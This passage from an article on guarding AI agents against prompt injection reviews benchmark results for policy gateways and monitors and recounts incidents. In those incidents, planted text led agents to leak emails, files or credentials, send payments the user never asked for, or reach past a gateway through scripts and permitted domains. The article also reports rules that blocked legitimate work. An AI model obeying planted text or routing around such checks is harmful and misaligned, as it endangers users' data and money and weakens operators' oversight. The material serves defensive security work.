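| Simple argument checks | The arguments as well | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | The arguments, allowing for ways to disguise them | 6 |
| Task-bound permissions | Whether this task needs this exact action, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 |

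The drop from 18 to 6 came from better code for reading the arguments, so a sensible rule can still fail if the program that applies it reads them badly.

The researchers then ran two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through the same tasks, with 156 attack episodes for each model and defence. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and of ordinary tasks that the agent completed:

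| Defence | Attacks, 1.5B | Attacks, 7B | Tasks, 1.5B | Tasks, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Tool allow-list | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1.3% | 7.7% | 71% | 99% |
| Spotlighting and a detector, no monitor | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, so nearly all the protection came from the monitor. It also helped the smaller model with its ordinary tasks by blocking unauthorised calls. Without a defence, that model made such calls in 40% of ordinary episodes, even though no attack prompted them.

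In the last row, marking untrusted text and using the same model as a detector stopped every attack on the larger model, while the strictest monitor let some through. But these attacks were fixed texts, and detectors have done badly against attackers who adapt.

All 14 attacks that got past the strictest monitor came from one task. The user had asked for a report on a pressure reading, and the planted text told the agent to falsify it. The agent was supposed to write that report, so a check on the tool, the file and the destination found nothing wrong.

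For the paper's other results, Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model that obeys every planted instruction and tries every variant. Attacks on the strictest monitor succeeded in 23.1% of episodes, but none caused severe harm. Average harm was 0.69 on a scale of 10, compared with 7.08 for the tool allow-list and 10 with no defence. Harm rose to 1.62 when the policy was incomplete, with each rule having an 80% chance of being present. Adding a simulated human reviewer for calls made after the agent had read untrusted text reduced harm from 0.69 to 0.26. Without a monitor, the same reviewer eventually let a severe action through in every episode.

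The figure of 0.69 means a successful attack scored about 3, the rating for writing a file. The researchers rated each tool rather than what the agent did with it, so a false pressure report counts as a minor harm even if it could lead a plant operator into a dangerous decision. They acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the strictest monitor's permissions were the same list the judging program used, so the monitor's low attack rates are partly built in. The 99% task completion is presumably partly built in too, since a company has no complete list of what each request authorises. The researchers also wrote all 13 tasks and say their results are not evidence about frontier models.

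*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) found the same kind of leftover attack on part of AgentDojo. The agent ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, with access only to the functions each task needed. Attacks still succeeded in 52 of 747 attempts, or 7%, compared with 48% when every function was available. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls that a fooled model made to functions it hadn't been given, so the 52 successful attacks must have used actions that the user's own task required.

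### Rules written by hand

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a policy on OpenClaw, a working agent. They ran it on a server with live test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Their 169 cases covered seven channels for planted text and five goals, such as forwarding private email or transferring cryptocurrency. Without the defence, attack success rates ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

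Attacks through group chats succeeded every time on all five models, and they accounted for 15 of the 18 successes against Opus 4.6. OpenClaw passed group messages to the model under the user role, so a stranger's message carried the same tag as the owner's. Correct tags might have prevented some of these attacks without any policy.

The defence has two layers. The first searches incoming text for typical injection phrases before the model reads it. The second applies fixed rules to each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Besides the standard rules, Zhao and colleagues added seven of their own, covering matters such as wallet keys, firewall settings and external file sharing. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested with the defence, attack success fell from 27.2% to zero. On 123 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, the defence held eight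 of the agent's 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

The policy appears to make almost no errors of either kind, but the test made both kinds easy to avoid. The researchers wrote the seven rules for the attacks in their own benchmark. They also counted a call held for review as a stopped attack, although a reviewer with approval fatigue might have let it through. The rules had few chances to block ordinary work by mistake because they didn't cover many of the tools that the ordinary tasks used. The researchers expect more interruptions where an agent handles more sensitive resources. For example, one rule holds email actions for review, which could interrupt much of the work of an agent that answers email all day.

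The interruption rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per task. Nine interruptions are 1% of the calls, but if each fell in a different task, they affected 7% of the tasks. The researchers counted interruptions but did not report how many tasks the agent finished.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) put a gateway with a strict list of permitted payees in front of AgentDojo's banking tools. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% because the gateway blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The two current models in the test had already resisted every attack without the gateway, so here the policy only blocked legitimate work. The test was very small, with 20 pairs of tasks and attacks per condition, and used a standard attack text. But an administrator could easily leave out a legitimate payee, because nobody can list in advance everyone a customer will want to pay.

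### Rules written from the user's request

An administrator's policy has to permit whatever any task might need. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a narrower policy for each request:

1. The model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool outputs. It lists the tools the task needs and limits their arguments. Ordinary code refuses every other call.
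2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the result might require a change to the policy. It makes this decision without seeing the result, so planted text can't influence it.
3. If a change may be necessary, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
4. A solver, which is software that can prove logical statements, compares the two policies. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when *A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*. Any other change needs approval.

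Suppose a user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy has to expand, and somebody must approve the expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to that one recipient, which needs no approval. If one of the messages contains planted text asking for the whole inbox, the model may be fooled into proposing permission to send email. The solver will classify this as an expansion, however the attacker justified it.

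On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before on both benchmarks. In these tests the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user, so the results don't depend on the solver's guarantee, which only holds if someone refuses bad expansions. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which cut the rate to 2.5% on AgentDojo without any updates. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

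Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a user would face far fewer prompts than with a client that asks about every action, but each decision is harder. As with Zhu and Wang's certificates, a request to "deal with ticket 812" provides no basis for allowing a particular refund in the first policy. An expansion based on the ticket would add the permission to pay $450, and the employee would have to judge the claim.

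Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the tool calls the task needs. They left two such attacks, in which planted text steers the agent towards a different hotel, out of their AgentDojo tests. Their 1.0% attack success rate therefore excludes some of the attacker's calls that a policy would let through.

A policy can also be too loose because the request was vague. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B both as the agent and to write the policies. They compared it with their own system, which takes its rules from a written company policy:

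| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

All 16 attacks that got past Progent were in four tasks where the user hadn't named the recipient's account, such as a request to pay a bill the same way as last month. The policy had no account number to check against, so it allowed the attacker's. In other tasks the policy was too narrow for the agent to finish. ROPE, which also sets its rules from the request, had similar problems when a cheaper model wrote them.

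Yu and colleagues were testing a competing system, and with only 16 user tasks, the gap between the two systems on ordinary work could be due to chance. But the explanation for the 16 failures doesn't depend on who ran the test.

### Rules compiled from a written policy

NOMOS starts from the kind of document that a company already gives its staff. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing from a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times, then ordinary code checks the candidates and keeps those that most runs agree on. After that, no model is involved in deciding whether to allow a call.

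Many of the candidate rules would have caused serious problems if enforced. One shop rule, meant to make the agent verify the customer's identity first, banned every tool until it had done so, including the two lookup tools that verify identity, so the agent could never have started work. The code repaired this by exempting any tool that satisfies the rule's own condition. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidates from an airline's policy and 13% of those from the shop's. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate set of candidates, 8 of the resulting 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work.

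These checks don't show whether a rule means the same as the policy clause it came from. One telecoms policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should do it. Replaying the rules over recordings of an unrestricted agent revealed the mistake. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

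Another mistake survived every stage. The airline's policy prohibits modifying basic economy flights, but elsewhere it allows those passengers to change cabin. The compiled rule blocked both. A rule that the researchers had written by hand to check the compiled ones did the same, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal the mistake. A stronger language model exposed it when reviewing a sample of refusals against the full policy, though it misread the clause in one of the four cases.

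Some disputes could not be settled from the policy document. The airline requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, but it is unclear whether one "yes" can cover several changes. The unrestricted agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each needs its own "yes", and in 36.8% if one "yes" covers every change the agent has announced. AWS tells administrators that policies must be clear and unambiguous, and Cedar's analysis can find rules that contradict each other, but only the airline can decide which reading it intended.

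NOMOS cut the violations to 2.6%. Nobody was attacking the agent, so these were its own mistakes. The share of airline tasks it completed on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That increase could be chance, but the gain was statistically significant when the agent had to succeed two, three or four times in a row. The agent received an explanation with each refusal and could try something else, so a blocked call doesn't always mean a failed task.

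### Why the cost ranges from 5 points to 76

Yu and colleagues also wrote one-page policies for all four AgentDojo settings and compiled them:

| Setting | Attack success, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

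All four policies let the agent act only on people, accounts and addresses that the user named, though the banking policy also allows anyone in the payment history. Bank customers usually name the payee or have paid them before. But Slack users ask the agent to read an article that a colleague posted and send a summary to the team. The agent finds the link in a message, and an attacker's link would arrive in the same way. CaMeL's strict policies lost tasks for a similar reason.

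The support agent is more like the Slack agent, because it takes order numbers from tickets. But the retailer's database records who owns each order, while a chat service has no record of which links are safe to open.

The zero for banking also excludes some successful manipulation. In 8 of the 288 attack runs, planted text asked for a payment and the agent sent one to somebody in the user's payment history. The rule allowed this, and the benchmark didn't count it because the money never reached the attacker. With a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250. Of that, $40,000 went out in four instalments during a task where the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they haven't tested this. They also warn that someone who can get into the payment history, perhaps by sending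 the user a small sum, would become a permitted payee.

### Is it enough to bound the harm?

Defenders of policies reply that a policy doesn't have to catch every attack. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent to a customer service worker, whom outsiders constantly try to mislead. The employer limits what the worker can do so that a successful deception does less harm. On this view, the $500 rule didn't fail when it allowed the $450 refund, because it was only meant to prevent larger refunds, such as one for $5,000.

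This is a good answer for the retailer if the limit covers the total. A cap on each refund limits only one payment, so an attacker who can open 100 accounts can ask for $450 a hundred times. A $10,000 cap would have allowed each of the Llama agent's four instalments. If the retailer also limited refunds per customer and per day, it would know its worst possible loss in advance and could decide whether to accept it.

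A policy offers less assurance when nobody can quantify the harm from the worst action it permits. The policy allowed the false pressure report, and the harm from that report depends on what somebody does after reading it. For such actions, the operator needs to confirm the fact with another source, such as the pressure sensor itself, or have a person check the report.

Limiting the harm an attacker can do also doesn't keep a policy from blocking the user's legitimate calls. A policy that forbids all refunds stops the attacker from getting one, but it also makes the agent useless for legitimate refunds. A defender who relies on limiting harm must still show that the policy allows the user's work, and the evidence for that comes from benchmark tasks that researchers chose.

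Attacks would be far rarer in real workloads than in these tests. Suppose the support agent makes 100,000 legitimate calls in a year and planted text prompts another 100. A policy that catches every attack but also interrupts 1% of legitimate calls, as the *LivePI* defence did, would make 1,100 interruptions, 1,000 of them mistakes. Employees reviewing them would learn that approving the call is nearly always right. If the policy interrupted only 0.01% of legitimate calls, just 10 of its 110 interruptions would be mistakes, and reviewers would have good reason to check each one. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks is too small to show which rate a company should expect.

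The retailer could find out by running its policy in log-only mode for a few weeks. Employees would judge a sample of the calls the policy would have blocked and a sample of those it would have allowed, without knowing which were which. The first sample would show how often the policy stops legitimate work, and the second could reveal attacks that broke no rule. Log-only mode can't show whether an agent would recover from a refusal, so the retailer would also need to enforce the policy on part of its traffic and count the tickets that employees had to finish by hand. It should also record every rule that staff loosen, since a policy they keep relaxing will soon protect less than it did in the test.

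If most of the wrongly blocked calls are of a few kinds, such as refunds for expensive appliances, the retailer can add an exception backed by the courier's record or send those cases to an employee. If they are spread across the agent's ordinary work, as in the Slack tests, no small change to the rules will fix them, and the retailer would have to accept more risk or give the agent a narrower job.

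## Whether every action passes through the check

Even a perfect refund policy can't block a refund that bypasses the gateway enforcing it. A reference monitor must always be invoked, so every route from the agent to the retailer's money has to run through the gateway. The retailer can test this by switching the gateway off and having the agent try to issue a refund. If the refund goes through, there is another route, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out because the tester may not have found it.

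A rule in the refund server checks every call to that server, but no other actions. If an employee's laptop also holds a key to the retailer's payment provider, a program on the laptop can pay out money without calling the refund server.

### Routes that miss a gateway

At a conference in Toronto, Michael Forrester of Accenture described an employee who wanted an agent to send an email. The company hadn't given the agent an email tool, so the agent wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook, using the employee's own access. Greenberg retells the story in *Your Agent Has a Side Door* and notes that Forrester didn't consider this a security violation, because the agent used only what was already on an approved machine. Nobody had attacked this agent, but an agent following planted text could have sent an email the same way.

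Greenberg recommends starting from an action, listing every route to it, and writing down whose identity the service receives on each. For the retailer, the list might look like this:

| Route to a refund | Does the call pass through the gateway? | Whose rights apply at the refund server |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool | Yes | Those in the token that the gateway checked |
| A shell command that contacts the refund server | No | Those of any credential on the machine |
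| A tool server on the employee's laptop | Not normally, because the client connects to it directly | Those of the credential in its settings |
| A browser in which the employee has logged in | No | The employee's |

The routes that bypass the gateway often give the agent broader permissions than the one that goes through it. The retailer may have given the refund tool an identity with few permissions, while the shell and the browser run with all of the employee's permissions.

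Tool servers on the user's machine are hard to control. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), the company tried running them inside the virtual machine that isolates Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, but moved them out because they were harder to audit there, updates to the virtual machine broke them, and some needed other programs on the user's computer, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. Administrators can turn them all off on managed devices, and Cowork's cloud sessions don't run them.

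An agent that operates the screen can also bypass the check. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that when Claude controls a user's desktop directly, its actions skip the permission framework that governs its other tools.

A check can also run too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files take effect before the user had answered the question "Do you trust this folder?" Code from an untrusted project could already have run by the time the question appeared. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the client wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings.

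### Making the gateway the only path

An operator can close routes around the check by keeping credentials away from the agent, limiting its network access, and configuring tool servers to accept calls only from the gateway.

Claude Code's web version keeps GitHub credentials away from the agent. The agent's requests go to a proxy, which checks, for example, that they change only the permitted branch. According to Anthropic, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards a request only after this check. A script written by the agent could try to contact GitHub without going through the proxy, but it would have no token.

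Network limits are needed because the agent may get hold of a credential anyway. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, the model and its classifiers had little basis for refusing or blocking the request. Anthropic concluded that only the agent's environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking the upload and keeping the credentials file out of reach.

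Where the network limit is enforced also matters. In Cowork's cloud sessions, all traffic leaves through a proxy outside the sandbox, and nothing inside can reconfigure or bypass it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The only credentials in the sandbox are session tokens that expire within hours. Tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers make the calls to those services.

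Both measures require the operator to control the machine the agent runs on. The retailer can avoid this by having the refund server accept only calls that carry a credential held by the gateway. A script on an unmanaged laptop would then fail even with a valid employee login. But employees may also issue refunds through a web page, which an agent with a logged-in browser can use. The retailer would have to apply the same limits there or require a step the agent can't perform, such as touching a physical security key. If another company runs the service, the retailer may be unable to impose such a condition and would have to rely on keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

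### Gemini Spark

Google describes Gemini Spark, a personal agent it announced in May 2026, as combining several of these measures. According to Kurian (2026), in *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O*, each task runs in a new, temporary virtual machine. All traffic goes through Google's Agent Gateway, which applies rules against data loss, and the agent never gets direct access to users' credentials. Spark also needs the user's explicit approval for high-risk actions such as sending email.

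If that is accurate, a script like the one in Forrester's story would achieve little, because it would run without the user's login and could reach the network only through the gateway. A fooled agent could still misuse the accounts the user had connected, since it can make calls that use a credential without holding it.

Kurian runs Google Cloud and was writing for its customers. He gives no test results and doesn't explain what the data-loss rules block or which destinations the gateway permits. He also describes only the business version, so his post doesn't establish that the consumer version works the same way. When Google announced Spark, Willison could find no better information on how it would handle prompt injection. He hoped Google had made it "bullet-proof", given how much sensitive data people would connect to it.

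Companies that build their own agents on Google's platform can't assume the same arrangement. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announces that agent traffic "can now be routed" through Agent Gateway, so this routing is an option that somebody has to set up. Aviatrix, which sells network security for that platform, says agents there have unrestricted outbound internet access by default.

An outsider can check part of such a claim. In *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, derivai examined the machine behind one of Anthropic's agents and found that the only real path out was a proxy that decrypted and inspected each request. Every open connection went through it. A similar inspection of Spark could test whether all its traffic passes through the gateway, but not whether the gateway's rules are good.

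### Why a permitted destination can still leak

Private data can still get out even if every request passes through the gateway and the gateway allows only approved destinations. PromptArmor showed this with three products in the first half of 2026.

Superhuman makes an email program with an AI assistant. It limited the sites from which the assistant's replies could load content, but allowed a Google domain that also hosts online forms. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that text planted in one email could make the assistant submit the contents of other emails to an outsider's form. The user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail. A single reply leaked parts of more than 40 messages. PromptArmor reported the problem on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features the following Monday and had deployed fixes by the time the report came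 out in January.

Claude Cowork's virtual machine blocked most of the internet but allowed Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. The API also stores files for anyone with an Anthropic account. Two days after Cowork's release in January, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that planted text could lead the agent to upload a user's documents to somebody else's account. Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine didn't prevent this, because the attacker had supplied their own. Johann Rehberger had earlier reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product, and PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

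Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent normally asks for approval before it sends a message, but not when the recipient is its own user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May, describes how a fooled agent could send its user a message that, once opened in a different program, passed download links for the user's files to an outside server. The attack succeeded in all five trials. PromptArmor presented this as a risk of the product's design and reported no fix. Administrators can block file downloads, but users then can't print those files or open them in Microsoft's desktop applications.

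In each case, an allowed service could store or relay data for someone other than the user. Anthropic now regards a permitted domain as a "capability grant", because the permission covers every function a program can reach there. The retailer might allow the courier's website so that the agent can check deliveries. If that site also has a public enquiry form, the agent can use it to send customer data to the courier, and perhaps to any other businesses whose pages the site hosts. A rule that permits only a delivery lookup, with an order number as its only argument, would give the agent far fewer ways to leak data. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode goes further by blocking live web requests altogether.

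Anthropic's repair added a proxy that passes requests to the API only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so an outsider's key no longer works. The proxy had to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. The server's records didn't show which machine had sent a request, so an upload to the attacker's account looked like an ordinary upload by the account's owner. The disadvantage is that an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable the proxy.

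### From a restricted job to a privileged one

The maker of the coding agent Cline used Claude to sort the issues that strangers post on its GitHub page. The sorting job could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions. But it could run shell commands, and it shared some infrastructure with the nightly release job, which did have those credentials. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that text planted in an issue could therefore affect the release job and expose its credentials.

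The researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the sorting job within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. According to Likhith (2026), people downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but somebody could have used the same token to publish something far more harmful.

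Cline had restricted the job that read strangers' text, and the restriction on changing the code held. The harm came through a different job, which never read an issue. A gateway that checked each of the sorting agent's calls to GitHub would not have prevented it, because none of those calls was a request to publish. So the operator also has to consider what the agent can write that a more powerful program will later read. For the retailer, this could be a note on a customer's account that the finance team's agent reads when it approves large payments.

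Cline has since stopped its release jobs from using the shared infrastructure and replaced the long-lived publishing token with credentials tied to a particular release run. Staff who replace a credential must now test that the old one no longer works, because the management page they had relied on showed no active tokens while the exposed token still worked.

### Flaws in the gateway itself

A gateway that controls every route is also an attractive target. The flaw that the Agent Security Index lists in Docker's MCP gateway affected versions 0.21.0 to 0.42.1. This gateway starts tool servers as containers, which are packaged programs meant to run isolated from the rest of the machine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) explains that descriptive text supplied with a malicious container image could alter the command that started the container. The container could then reach the host's files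 and run code there with full administrative rights. The attack required the user, or a catalogue the user relied on, to refer to the malicious image.

Docker's advisory, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Argument injection via OCI image label YAML in Docker MCP Gateway* (2026), confirms the severity and fixed version given in the index. Docker learned of the flaw on 20 May 2026, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026), and the advisory appeared on 18 June. The gateway let outside text become part of a command, as in SQL injection, which ordinary validation can prevent. An attack did not require a language model to misbehave.

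INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in the same gateway that, in some configurations, let a malicious website use a visitor's browser to manipulate the tools behind the gateway. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.28.0.

A gateway without such a bug can still deliver planted text. In February 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon* reported that an MCP gateway had passed Docker's AI assistant the descriptions attached to container images. The gateway couldn't distinguish a description from an instruction, and planted text could make the assistant run code or leak data, depending on where it was installed.

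Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the part that failed in the Cowork leak was a proxy it had written itself. This fits the remaining requirement for a reference monitor, that the check be small enough to verify. A gateway that also starts containers, translates protocols and runs classifiers is much harder to verify than a single limit in the refund server.

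### Layers behind the gateway

These failures are the main argument for putting more checks behind the gateway. Let *c* be the share of harmful calls that pass through the gateway, and *m* the share of those that it wrongly allows. If nothing else stops them, the share that succeeds is:

```
(1 − c) + c × m

c = 0.90, m = 0.02:  11.8%
c = 0.90, m = 0:     10.0%
c = 0.95, m = 0.02:   6.9%
```

With these invented figures, a perfect policy would help less than closing half of the uncovered routes. A limit in the refund server also applies to the uncovered calls, so Greenberg wants the service that performs the action to be able to refuse it. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* similarly argues for enforcement beyond the gateway, at the earliest points an operator can trust. It calls for separate controls on how tools run, how they are managed, where they connect and what their content means.

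In August 2026, Google published a design for enforcing an agent's restrictions outside the model, using a refund agent as its example. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes three layers: a gateway with fixed rules, an isolated environment for any code the agent writes, and a database that verifies a digital signature on every change. Google recommends keeping the signing key in hardware that never releases it, so that a program that reaches the database by another route can't change anything unless it has permission to use the key. A fooled agent does have that permission, so a valid signature proves which agent requested the refund but not that the customer deserved it.

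Extra layers add less protection when they share a weakness. If the gateway and the refund server both accept the customer number that the model supplies, a false number will get past both.

Defenders of gateways reply that partial coverage is much better than none. A gateway can block an unauthorised call before it reaches any other system, and it leaves an audit trail. Google Cloud advertises both benefits for products that work with its own gateway. TrueFoundry, another gateway vendor, recommends one gateway and one audit trail for all of a company's agents, because each developer's built-in controls cover only that developer's products.

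The reply is convincing for an agent's ordinary mistakes. If 90% of its accidental overpayments would go through the refund tool, a limit at the gateway prevents them. The reply is weaker against an attacker who knows about an uncovered route and can direct the agent to it. Even without an attacker, *c* may fall once the gateway starts refusing calls, because a capable agent that can't use one route may look for another, as the agent in Forrester's story did.

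The gateway also can't log a call that it never receives. Even when it does log the call, Anthropic points out that after planted text has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before the model reads them, despite the delay and errors this introduces.

The retailer can also compare the gateway's log with the refund server's. If the server recorded 1,000 refunds last month and the gateway forwarded only 960 of them, the other 40 bypassed the gateway. Employees may have issued some of these through the refund page, which the retailer can confirm from their logins. It can use the rest to identify the routes it still has to close.
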